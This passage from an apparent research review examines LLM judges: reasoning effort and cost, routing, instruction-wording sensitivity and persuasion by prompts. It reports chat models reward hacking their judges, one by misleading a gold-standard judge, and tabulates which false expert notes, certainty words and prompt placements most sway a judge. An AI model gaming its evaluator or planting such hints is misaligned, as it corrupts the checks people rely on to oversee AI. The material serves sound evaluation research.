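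| Medium | 80.1 ($199) | 76.2 ($99) | 71.3 ($9.90) |
| High | 81.5 ($206) | 77.1 ($103) | 72.9 ($11.30) |
| Xhigh | 82.0 ($220) | 79.3 ($115) | 74.5 ($13.10) |
| Max | 82.0 ($250) | 80.9 ($155) | 75.7 ($15.50) |

More reasoning effort usually helped, but not always. Terra did better with no reasoning than at low or medium effort, and about as well as at high. Luna also did slightly better with none than at low. Wang and colleagues suggest that low effort may cut the model's reasoning short, which could be worse than not reasoning at all. They give only one figure per setting, so gaps of less than a point may be noise, but Terra's drop from none to low is 1.6 points. Moving a judge from "none" to "low" to avoid paying for higher settings may therefore not improve it, so the change is worth testing.

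A small model at high effort can be better value than a larger one at lower effort. Luna at max effort matched Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the price, and Terra at max beat Sol at medium for 22% less. Luna at max also slightly beat Sol with no reasoning, at a twelfth of the cost. However, Terra with no reasoning still beat Luna at max.

One of the four scores got worse with reasoning. Sol's score for judging whether a subgoal was feasible fell from 67.5 with no reasoning to 61.9 at max effort. Human annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at max effort, so reasoning made its judgments even more overoptimistic. The scoring may exaggerate the fall, because a step counts towards the feasibility score only if the judge has identified the right subgoal. Sol did so more often at max effort, so the two scores don't cover exactly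 the same steps.

Whether small models gain more from reasoning than large ones is less clear. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, had models judge pairs of answers to questions about images, on one criterion at a time. The changes in accuracy with reasoning, in points, were:

| Judge | Open-ended answers | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | +2.0 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | +6.5 | +13.8 |
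| InternVL3.5 38B | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | −0.6 | +2.5 |

The smaller models clearly gained more. The InternVL results are the cleaner test because they compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The two Qwen3-VL versions were trained separately, so the 13.8-point gain may partly reflect a better model. The larger models' losses are too small to count as harm, since a 1.6-point loss on the 425 verdicts about reasoning problems is about seven verdicts.

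In *OSWorld-Pro*, by contrast, the largest model gained the most from reasoning. Sol improved by 7.2 points from no reasoning to max effort, compared with 4.7 for Luna and 3.7 for Terra. The gain may depend on how hard the items are for the particular judge. Reasoning adds little if the judge would get the item right anyway, and it can't help if the item is too hard for the judge, as hard chat was for the 0.6B Qwen model. It could therefore help both a small judge on moderately hard items and a large judge on very hard ones.

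### Compute, tokens and money

Jayarao and colleagues report that the 4B judge uses 1.8 times as much compute, measured in arithmetic operations, when it reasons. Zhang and colleagues, using the same 4B model on other datasets, report that it uses 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens. The unit of measurement is the main difference between the two results.

A model needs roughly as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one. Judging prompts are long because they contain a question and two answers, so the prompt accounts for a large part of the compute with or without reasoning. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the judge writes a 200-token explanation, preceded by a 1,000-token trace when reasoning is on. Suppose also that the provider charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token.

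| What we count | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 200 | 1,200 | 6 |
| All tokens (roughly, compute) | 1,200 | 2,200 | 1.8 |
| Price, in input tokens | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |

All three ratios are for the same verdict. The ratio of output tokens depends heavily on how much the non-reasoning judge writes. If it wrote only five tokens, that ratio would rise to about 200, while compute would still only double.

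The ratio also depends on the kind of item. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it was 3.4 on a safety dataset and 11.2 on Magpie Ultra, a dataset of general instructions. Jayarao and colleagues found the same pattern in compute. For the 4B model, reasoning took 1.5 times as much compute on chat and 2.5 times as much on the reasoning category, where it was also most useful.

*OSWorld-Pro* is an extreme case because each task has about 145,000 input tokens, presumably mostly from screenshots. When Sol went from no reasoning to max effort, it produced 5.8 times as many output tokens, but its bill was only 1.3 times as high. For Terra and Luna, output rose to about nine times as many tokens and the bill to 1.6 times as much. The published totals imply that an output token cost five or six times as much as an input token.

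API customers should therefore compare bills, which depend on the length of their prompts. Teams that run a judge on their own hardware should consider both compute and waiting time. A model reads the prompt in parallel but writes its output one token at a time, so reasoning increases the delay by a factor closer to the output ratio than to the compute ratio.

### Routing between the two modes

If reasoning helps on some items and wastes money on others, a program could choose the mode for each item. Zhang and colleagues built a router that does this for a judge with a reasoning switch. It works as follows:

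1. Collect pairs of answers for which the better one is known. They used about 40,000.
2. Run the judge on each pair in both modes, and record whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took.
3. Convert the question and the two answers into a vector with a separate embedding model.
4. Train a small neural network to read the vector and choose a mode, subject to a limit on average cost.

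The basic objective is

maximise E[r(z, a)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

Here z is the item and a is the mode. The reward r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost, and C is the average budget per item. A verdict without reasoning has a cost of 1.

The training procedure penalizes each unit of compute by λ and raises λ when the router exceeds its budget. The router should use reasoning whenever the expected gain in accuracy is larger than λ times the extra compute. Suppose λ is 0.02. On a mathematics item, reasoning raises the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 85% and uses 8 units of compute instead of 1. The gain of 0.25 exceeds 0.02 × 7 = 0.14, so the router turns reasoning on. On a chat item, reasoning raises the chance from 92% to 94% and uses 4 units instead of 1. The gain of 0.02 is less than 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, so the judge answers without reasoning.

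A router trained on one mix of items may overspend or choose badly on another. Zhang and colleagues therefore train for the worst case among all mixes within a set distance of the training data:

maximise (lowest expected r) subject to (highest expected c) ≤ C

They do this by reweighting the training items. For accuracy, item i gets a weight proportional to exp((r̄ − r_i)/τ), where r_i is the item's reward and r̄ is the average reward. With τ = 1, an item the judge got wrong counts 2.7 times as much as one it got right. For cost, the weight is proportional to exp((c_i − c̄)/τ), so expensive items count more. A smaller τ makes the router more cautious.

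On items similar to its training data, the router matched the accuracy of a judge that always reasons, at about half the cost. Its gain over other routers was smaller. On benchmarks outside the training data, with Qwen3 4B and an average cost of 3.4 units, its accuracy was 85.8%, against 84.7% for another router at the same cost. Some of the paper's other comparisons are less even, because the router had a higher cost than the others, though it stayed under the limit.

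The main comparisons don't include the much simpler rule of turning reasoning on for mathematics and code and off for everything else. Because the benefit depends so strongly on the type of item, that rule might achieve much of the gain without 40,000 labelled pairs. For judges that always reason, the same method could in principle choose between two effort levels.

### Judges as training rewards

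A judge's mistakes do more harm when its scores are used to train another model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a controlled setting in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort as the "gold standard" and trained smaller Qwen 3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then used these judges to train three small chat models and scored the results with the gold standard.

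Liu and colleagues tested judges without reasoning that ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. All of them led to reward hacking, in which the chat model's scores from its own judge keep rising while its scores from the gold standard fall. Larger judges generally only delayed this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold standard's scores kept rising too.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on gold-standard reasoning of different lengths:

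| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha times 100. Chat models trained with the low-effort judge showed more reward hacking. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, and those trained with the high-effort judge did best on average.

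Agreement on a fixed test set was a poor guide to which judges were safe to train against. A 14B judge without reasoning, given rubrics written by the gold standard, reached an agreement of 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge in the table. Chat models trained with it still ended up reward hacking. Training pushes the chat model towards unusual answers that the judge overrates, and a test set of ordinary answers doesn't include them.

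Liu and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge had earned its high scores by misleading the gold-standard judge, not by answering well. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected used the same approach, and several rewrites of the gold-standard judge's prompt failed to stop it. The approach also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The small model scored 89.6% there, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The other two chat models didn't do as well on that benchmark.

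Reasoning alone doesn't explain why the gold standard's scores rose. The reasoning judges had also learned from the gold standard's traces, and when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those traces, the chat models went back to ordinary reward hacking. One likely explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold standard also picks up its weaknesses, so an output that misleads one will mislead the other. If so, the scores rose partly because the judges shared weaknesses. A second language model is then a weak safeguard for this kind of training, and people need to read samples of what the trained model writes.

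## Does rewording the instruction change the verdict?

Rewording the instruction does change some verdicts, and how often depends mainly on the kind of verdict. When a judge rates a text from 1 to 5, rewording changes about 18 more ratings in every 100 than an ordinary rerun does. When the judge answers yes or no, or picks one of two texts, rewording changes between three and six more verdicts in every 100. These averages come from JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt in September 2026 after withdrawing an earlier version. In a smaller test by Yagubyan, which covered only two judges, equivalent wordings changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

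### How the test works

JudgeSense has 880 items from existing datasets with human labels, divided into four tasks. The judge decides whether a statement is true (factuality), rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages, or picks the better of two chatbot answers (preference). Each task has five wordings of its instruction, and each item uses two of them. One factuality pair reads:

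- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The statement itself is identical in both prompts. Each judge receives each item four times, twice with wording A and twice with wording B. The measure of wording sensitivity is

loss = self-agreement − agreement across wordings

Agreement across wordings is the share of items on which wordings A and B lead to the same verdict. The subtraction removes the disagreement that reruns alone would cause, as it does for swapped answers.

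Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, and the rest come from seven other developers. The newest judges include Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. None are from OpenAI, and none are as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the judges at temperature zero and suppressed reasoning wherever the provider allowed it.

### How much agreement rewording costs

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss | Judges in the average | Clears the threshold? |
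|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | 19 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 0.057 | 24 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 0.045 | 20 | Narrowly misses |
| Relevance | A or B | 0.034 | 24 | No |

The threshold is a loss of 0.02, the smallest that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful in practice. If each judge counts as independent evidence, the loss reliably exceeds this threshold on all four tasks. But models from one developer share training data and methods, so a weakness in one Qwen model is likely to appear in the other six. Grouping judges by developer increases the uncertainty, and the loss then reliably exceeds the threshold only for coherence and factuality. The estimates for preference and relevance don't change, so wording may still affect those tasks. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would exceed it.

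The loss counts verdicts that changed in either direction. Most of the coherence ratings that changed moved by one point. If 18 ratings in 100 all rose by one point, the average would rise by 0.18, but if nine rose and nine fell, it would stay the same. Using the same wording for every system in a comparison gives some protection, because a shift that affects all the systems equally won't change their ranking. That protection is missing when someone compares scores from two papers that worded the instruction differently.

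### Why ratings change more than choices

A five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its answer. To measure this effect, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the coherence ratings into two groups, 4 or 5 and below 4. This removed 58.6% of the loss, so most of the apparent weakness on coherence comes from the scale. The remaining loss is about 0.075, which is 1.3 times the loss on factuality, down from three times before the merge.

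Consistent verdicts don't make yes-or-no judges more trustworthy, because having only two options can hide changes in a judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 95% under one wording and 55% under another. At temperature zero it answers "yes" both times, so the test records perfect agreement. On a five-point scale, the same drift might turn a 4 into a 3. The small loss on relevance could mean that judges are steady when they choose between passages, or that two options are too few to reveal the instability. JudgeSense can't distinguish between these explanations.

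Dev and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they reworded the judged text and left the instruction alone. Their four judges were robust on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts but less so on student essays scored from 1 to 6. After paraphrasing, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the essays the expected score only 40% of the time. It might have missed some of those scores on the original essays too, since the test compares its scores with the expected ones and not with its own earlier scores. On the essays and one of the safety benchmarks, the judges did worst after layout changes, such as extra blank lines or indentation, but spacing is easy to standardise before judging.

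### How a noisy judge can look insensitive

Ranking judges by their loss can pick the wrong one. These are two judges' results on coherence:

| Judge | Self-agreement | Agreement across wordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.670 | 0.616 | 0.054 |

DeepSeek loses about a quarter as much agreement as Haiku when the instruction is reworded, yet it is clearly the less stable judge. It changes 33% of its ratings even when the prompt stays the same, while Haiku changes only 21% when the instruction is different. Dividing the two agreement figures instead of subtracting them still makes DeepSeek look more stable, since it keeps 92% of its agreement and Haiku keeps 79%.

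A little algebra shows what goes wrong. For one item, let p_k be the probability of verdict k under wording A, and q_k its probability under wording B. Two runs with A agree with probability Σp_k², two runs with B agree with probability Σq_k², and one run of each agree with probability Σp_k q_k. The expected loss is therefore

½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²) − Σp_k q_k = ½ Σ(p_k − q_k)²

Because the loss squares each change in probability, it shrinks quickly when a judge is noisy. Suppose one judge always rates a summary 4 under wording A and 3 under wording B. The probability of each rating changes by 1, so the loss is 1. A noisier judge gives a 4 in 70% of runs and a 3 in the other 30% under wording A, and the reverse under B. The probability of each rating changes by 0.4, so the loss is 0.16. Rewording changes the usual rating of both judges from 4 to 3, but the loss makes the noisy one seem about six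 times less sensitive.

The threshold is 0.02 and not zero because almost any pair of wordings would show a loss greater than zero with enough data. Under the same formula, the expected loss is positive unless the two wordings produce exactly the same probabilities.

Because some judges are noisy, Bellibatlu and colleagues publish but do not interpret results where self-agreement is below 0.90. This rule sets aside 13 of the 100 combinations of judge and task: six on coherence, five on preference and one on each of the other two tasks. Adding DeepSeek's excluded coherence result to the 19 that meet the threshold would lower the average loss from 0.181 to about 0.175, so including an unsteady judge would make the group look slightly steadier.

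The rule limits the averages to judges that repeat their own verdicts fairly well. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Noise shrinks the loss gradually, so a judge with a self-agreement of 0.91 still looks slightly less sensitive than it is. It makes more sense to compare losses only between judges with similar self-agreement.

A configuration error can also make verdicts look unaffected by rewording when they aren't. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, a wrong decoding parameter lowered self-agreement so far that it could have hidden the entire effect of rewording, and nothing in the output distinguished this from real stability.

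### Agent harnesses and direct API calls

Many teams run a judge inside an agent harness instead of calling it directly. A harness is software that connects a model to tools and instructions, and it may also determine the decoding settings. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a judge both ways and found that the loss from rewording was smaller inside the harness, because self-agreement fell more than agreement across wordings did.

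They had expected the extra noise to make the effect of wording stand out more. The formula above implies the opposite, at least for simple noise. If noise replaces a share ε of verdicts with random ones that don't depend on the wording, every difference p_k − q_k is multiplied by 1 − ε, and the loss is multiplied by (1 − ε)². With ε at 0.3, the loss falls by about half. The smaller loss is therefore no reason to prefer the harness. A team that plans to run its judge in a harness should test it there, since a result from direct API calls may not carry over.

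### Model size, reasoning and host

The choice of judge makes a large difference on coherence. Among the 19 judges with high enough self-agreement, the largest and smallest losses differ by 0.270. By comparison, the typical judge's losses on its most and least sensitive tasks differ by 0.146.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that model size within a family did not predict stability. Their judges include Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This is a narrow test, but it shows that a larger model in the same family is not necessarily a more stable judge. Small differences between individual judges also deserve little weight, because 36 of the 87 results that pass the self-agreement rule are too imprecise to detect a loss as large as the one they report.

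JudgeSense can't show whether reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to wording, because it doesn't compare reasoning models with others and it suppressed reasoning where it could. In the withdrawn version, DeepSeek-R1's agreement across wordings on coherence fell from 0.653 to 0.528 when the output limit was raised from 20 tokens to 1,024. This is very weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge more sensitive. The result covers one judge and has no self-agreement figure for comparison. It also isn't clear what the 20-token condition measured, since 20 tokens is too few for a normal reasoning trace.

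DeepSeek V4 Flash appears twice in the results, once through Novita and once through Alibaba's DashScope, but these may be different models. The DashScope entry is a dated version, 0731, which Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* describes as the official release that replaced a preview. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned the model again for this release without changing its architecture. The Novita name has no date and may still have pointed to the April preview, so a difference between the two entries could come from the host, the fine-tuning or both.

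### When the wording changes the format or causes a refusal

Rewording the instruction can change the format of a judge's answer without changing its verdict. JudgeSense counts a response as a disagreement when its software can't read the answer, so a formatting problem can look like a changed verdict.

On the relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a loss of 0.158, far above the average of 0.034. But the software couldn't read 33% of its responses on one side of the wording pairs, compared with 12% on the other. Two of the five relevance instructions ask for A or B but don't say to write nothing else, which may explain some of that gap. The result is excluded because Sonnet's self-agreement was 0.789, below the required 0.90.

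Sonnet also refused about a quarter of the relevance requests, which involve medical texts about COVID-19. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. JudgeSense reasonably excludes refusals from its agreement figures, since they contain no verdict. But the wording can affect whether a judge refuses, so the remaining items aren't a random sample. Sonnet's agreement across wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on what the missing verdicts would have been.

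*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompts comes from rigid scoring, which marks correct answers wrong for their unexpected form. When Hua and colleagues had a language model score the answers instead, the tested models performed much more consistently across prompts and their rankings became more stable.

Hua and colleagues reword the question that a tested model answers, while Bellibatlu and colleagues reword the instruction that the judge follows. Both findings can be true, because a judge may recognise the same correct answer in many forms and still be sensitive to the wording of its instruction.

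However, Bellibatlu and colleagues' reply to the objection about scoring is unconvincing. They say lenient scoring can't inflate their results because their parsing is strict, but Hua and colleagues' objection is to strict scoring, and strict parsing did add to the apparent disagreement in the Sonnet result. The 0.90 rule removes that case but not necessarily milder ones. Recalculating the losses using only readable responses would be a fair check, and the published decision logs should make it possible.

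### What went wrong in the first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their paper after review and openly describe its defects. They had said its 75 test items came from established benchmarks, but had written them into the code themselves. The correct answer came first in every pairwise item, a fault shared by the standard software for loading RewardBench. One factuality instruction also asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes" and made a judge that answered both wordings correctly appear to contradict itself.

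In that version, the reversed question produced an apparent flip rate of about 37% for all thirteen judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues no longer stand by that number. Such a nearly uniform rate suggests a fault in the test, because thirteen different models are unlikely to share a weakness to the same degree. Other figures from the withdrawn data may still circulate and are best ignored, such as an agreement across wordings of 0.992 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coherence and 0.387 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

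The rebuilt benchmark had new defects at first:

- The program that assigned wordings to items moved in step with the one that alternated true and false statements. The pair of wordings therefore revealed the correct answer.
- Some chatbot answers appeared in several pairs with contradictory labels, so a consistent judge would have been wrong on nearly half the preference items.
- To stop judges from scoring well by choosing the longer answer, the builders removed some pairs in which the longer one had won. They chose which pairs to remove by how close the human vote was, and this left one group much harder than the other.

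Bellibatlu and colleagues found these faults by testing how often simple rules that ignore the meaning of the texts would be right. The faults didn't show up in the labels, the sources or the overall statistics. In the final version, always choosing A is right 50% of the time, choosing the longer answer is right 51% of the time on preference, and choosing the passage that shares more words with the query is right 54% of the time on relevance. Anyone building a private test set for a judge can run these checks in minutes without calling a model.

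No judge earned a low loss by giving nearly everything the same label, because even the most lopsided result on any task was only about as uneven as a 70–30 split between two labels.

### Do the paired instructions mean the same thing?

The measure is valid only if both wordings mean the same thing. If they don't, a judge that follows each one correctly will seem unstable. Bellibatlu and colleagues check automatically that the two instructions allow the same answers, name the right task, don't reverse the question and aren't near-copies. These checks can't establish that the instructions mean the same thing, and independent readers haven't confirmed that they do in the current version.

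Some of the rewordings seem closer in meaning than others. The coherence instructions all define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent, and differ mostly in whether they ask the judge to rate, score or assign a number, so a difference in meaning is unlikely to explain the largest loss in the study. The two factuality instructions quoted earlier may differ slightly more in meaning, because a statement can be factually correct and still too misleading to call accurate. For preference, one instruction asks for the "better" response and another for the "stronger" one, which a reader might take to mean the one with the stronger argument.

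An independent check would take fairly little work. Five wordings make ten pairs per task, so there are only 40 pairs to compare across all 880 items. Several people could apply both wordings in a pair to the same borderline cases. If their answers changed no more often between the two wordings than when they applied the same wording twice, the assumption would be much better supported.

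## Do stakes and hints in the prompt sway a judge, and does its reasoning show it?

A hint about the verdict can sway a judge strongly. In one set of tests, a false note saying an expert had reached the opposite conclusion overturned about a quarter of the judges' correct verdicts. Telling a judge how its scores will affect the model being evaluated has a much smaller effect, and on some data perhaps none. Judges mention the hint in their reasoning only some of the time, so reasoning that omits it is poor evidence that the hint had no effect.

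### Telling the judge what its scores will do

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges become more lenient when the prompt says that a model's future depends on the result. They had three open-weight judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The judges were Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the only one that writes a reasoning trace. Some responses were plainly safe, some were refusals and some were overtly harmful. Others were subtly harmful, such as an answer that explained a dangerous chemical reaction as general knowledge and left out the safety warnings.

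The experiment used four system prompts. The baseline read only "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three added a short note about the evaluation. One said that low-scoring models would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

Gupta and colleagues report that the judges became more lenient under all three notes. The share of responses they flagged as unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. The paper's most prominent example is DeepSeek-R1 judging the subtly harmful responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It flagged 33.1% of these responses at baseline and 23.3% with the deployment note, a drop of about 14 responses out of 150.

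The published averages are supposed to cover HarmBench and a second safety benchmark, WildGuard, but they don't match the detailed results in the paper's appendix. Averaging those results over both benchmarks gives shifts of 0.3 to 2.6 points, with an overall mean of 1.6 instead of the published 2.9. Five of the nine published averages match the HarmBench results alone.

### How strong is the evidence for leniency?

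To show that the leniency is systematic, Gupta and colleagues count results across 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, type of response and note. They say that 58 shifts were zero or negative, and that this would happen less than once in a thousand times by chance. The appendix gives 56, and ten of those are exactly zero. An unchanged result is not evidence of leniency, so it shouldn't count in favour of the claim. The full count is:

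| Judge | HarmBench: lenient / unchanged / stricter | WildGuard: lenient / unchanged / stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 11 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 1 / 1 |

The pattern is clear on HarmBench but less so on WildGuard, where 16 shifts were lenient and 13 were stricter, and most of the lenient ones came from a single judge.

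The test also treats the 72 results as independent, although the three notes share one baseline. If a judge happens to flag unusually many responses in the baseline run, all three notes will seem to make it more lenient. Averaging the three shifts for each baseline leaves 24 results, of which 17 are more lenient, five are stricter and two show no change. A split at least this far toward leniency would happen by chance a little under 1% of the time. That is still evidence of leniency, but weaker than the paper suggests. The 24 results also aren't fully independent, because the judges assessed the same responses.

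DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed on a rerun even without a note. Gupta and colleagues didn't repeat the baseline to measure this. If a rerun changed 15% of the verdicts on 150 responses, equally often in each direction, the number of flags would differ between two identical runs with a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.15) = 4.7 responses, or about 3 points. Most of R1's shifts are no larger than that. The fall of 9.8 points is harder to attribute to noise, but it is the largest of R1's 24 shifts on the two benchmarks. On the matching WildGuard responses, R1 was 2.4 points stricter with the same note.

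The other two judges ran at temperature zero, so sampling can't explain their shifts. But the experiment had no neutral note for comparison, and rewording a prompt can change verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. The notes also contained more than the consequences. The shutdown note, for instance, called the evaluation "a critical safety audit", which might change what a judge counts as unsafe.

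The pattern of effects also fits poorly with the idea that judges react to the stakes. Gupta and colleagues predicted that shutdown would produce more leniency than retraining, and that deployment would make judges stricter. In the appendix, the average shift towards leniency is 2.2 points for retraining, 1.3 for shutdown and 1.2 for deployment. The researchers suggest that any high-stakes setting triggers a habit of avoiding conflict. A simpler explanation is that adding almost any context to a one-line system prompt shifts borderline verdicts a little.

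The judges shifted in both directions on a third dataset, ordinary questions from MT-Bench, which the 72 results leave out. All three became stricter towards refusals under every note, by as much as 11.3 points for DeepSeek-V3. R1's shifts were larger, but each rests on only about ten responses. But DeepSeek-V3 also became 12.5 points more lenient towards flawed answers under the deployment note.

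Leniency can also make a judge more accurate. Qwen wrongly flagged 10% of the plainly safe HarmBench responses at baseline and 7.3% under each note. The worrying shifts are on harmful responses. For example, Qwen went from flagging 96% of the overtly harmful ones to flagging 92%.

The judges also had no definition of "safe" or "unsafe" to apply, which left plenty of room for context to affect their verdicts. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional narratives did not change how any of eight language models made decisions under explicit rules. The data were about 19 times more probable if the narratives had no effect than if they had an effect of the size assumed plausible in the analysis. The models weren't judging another model's output, but the result suggests that a precise rubric may protect a judge from this kind of framing.

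### Telling the judge what someone else concluded

A judge's prompt often contains an earlier opinion, such as a reviewer's comment or a label from a cheaper screening model. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested what happens when that opinion is wrong. Their judges assessed the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The judges also had tools and could query a database or run tests before giving a verdict. Automatic checks established the correct verdict.

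Four judges assessed each task three times without a hint, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict. They then ran each judge three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. These are the shares of initially correct verdicts that the note overturned:

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|
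| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5% | 28% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% |

The most accurate judge was also the easiest to sway. The rates varied even more between types of task, from 3% for Sonnet on software fixes to 77% for Qwen on databases, though the 77% figure is based on only 47 verdicts. The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 40%.

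Taking majorities reduces ordinary variation between runs, though Brown and colleagues say it removes this variation entirely. If a judge is right in 60% of its runs on a task, a second majority of three will still be wrong 35% of the time. A weaker note, from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work, overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note. Random variation should affect both figures about equally, so it can account for roughly 8 points of the 26 at most, and most of the expert note's effect must be real.

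The direction of the hint mattered as well. On four of the five types of task, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success:

| Task | False claim of failure | False claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software fixes | 21% | 36% |

Brown and colleagues suggest that software fixes are different because the agent's work often includes passing tests, which make a claim of failure harder to believe. They also say the benchmark may have leaked into the judges' training data.

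### Which hints have the most effect?

To find out what gives a hint its force, Brown and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts at a task and a list of seven or nine types of error. The judge marked the errors it found, first without a hint and then with a note about all the errors on the list. The effect is

(errors marked with the note − errors marked without it) / (errors on the list − errors marked without it)

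If the judge marks two of seven errors on its own and five with the note, the effect is 3/5, or 60%.

| What changed in the note | Effect |
|---|---|
| **Claim or request** | |
| States that the errors are present | 65% |
| Says that an expert flagged them and asks for a check | 22% |
| **Source of the claim** | |
| Domain expert | 80% |
| Reviewer | 69% |
| No further source | 62% |
| Automated checker | 54% |
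| Earlier language-model judge | 38% |
| **Certainty** | |
| "Definitely" | 62% |
| "Likely" | 41% |
| "Appearing to" | 35% |
| "Possibly" | 22% |

Stating a finding in the prompt swayed the judge about three times as much as asking it to check for that finding. Phrasing the claim as an instruction ("Treat this trajectory as...") reduced the effect to 46%, still about twice the effect of asking the judge to check. The judge discounted claims attributed to an automated checker or another language model, so naming a weak source also seems better than naming none.

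Small gaps in the table deserve little weight, because two notes that attributed the same claim to an expert in slightly different words had effects of 65% and 80%. The test also covers only one judge. It has no correct answers for the individual errors, so it measures how much the notes swayed the judge, not how often the judge was wrong.

The effect of the strongest note also depended on where it appeared in the prompt. It was 77% in the system prompt and 66% in a user message at the end, but only 43% as a single line in the record of the agent's work.

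### Is it a mistake to defer to an expert?

Deferring to an expert can make a judge more accurate. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and an expert 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a pass or fail verdict, the expert is right 75% of the time. In the experiment, though, the note always contradicted the judge, so it carried no information about the task. Deference is also a problem when the judge is meant to check the earlier opinion independently.

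The simplest remedy Brown and colleagues tried was one line telling Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With this warning, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%. It also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%, which they consider a serious drawback. But most verdicts are correct to begin with, so the warning still reduces the overall harm. If 75 of 100 verdicts are correct, the note overturns about 13 and corrects about 7 without the warning, a net loss of 6. With the warning, it overturns about 4 and corrects 3, a net loss of about 1. The warning may work less well against hints that its writer didn't anticipate.

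### A rebuttal in conversation or a side-by-side comparison

People also put pressure on a model by disagreeing with its answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and found cases where another model answered differently. In one setup, they sent the model the other model's full reasoning as a user's reply to its first answer. In the other, the model acted as a judge and saw both answers together.

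On average, the models adopted the other answer 56.1% of the time after a rebuttal and 43.6% of the time as judges. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap (86.0% against 56.5%). GPT-4o mini adopted the other answer less often after a rebuttal (37.6%) than as a judge (46.1%), and DeepSeek-V3's difference was not statistically significant.

Side-by-side judging helped accuracy much less than one might expect from these figures. The judges abandoned a correct answer less often than after a rebuttal (31% against 45%), but they also corrected a wrong one less often (56% against 66%). If half the original answers are correct, final accuracy is about 62% with side-by-side judging and 61% after a rebuttal.

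The two prompts differed in more than framing. The judging prompt called for an analysis of both lines of reasoning before the answer, while the rebuttal prompt called for only a letter. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the chance to reason first.

A bare assertion was more persuasive than a full argument. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C" (or whichever letter the other model had chosen), the models switched 84.5% of the time. They switched 24.1% of the time when a more formal prompt gave the same letter and asked them to assess it. This resembles Brown and colleagues' finding that claims sway a judge more than requests to check. Asking a judge to reconsider in the same conversation is therefore a poor test of its first verdict if the question reveals the answer the user expects.

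### Does the reasoning reveal the influence?

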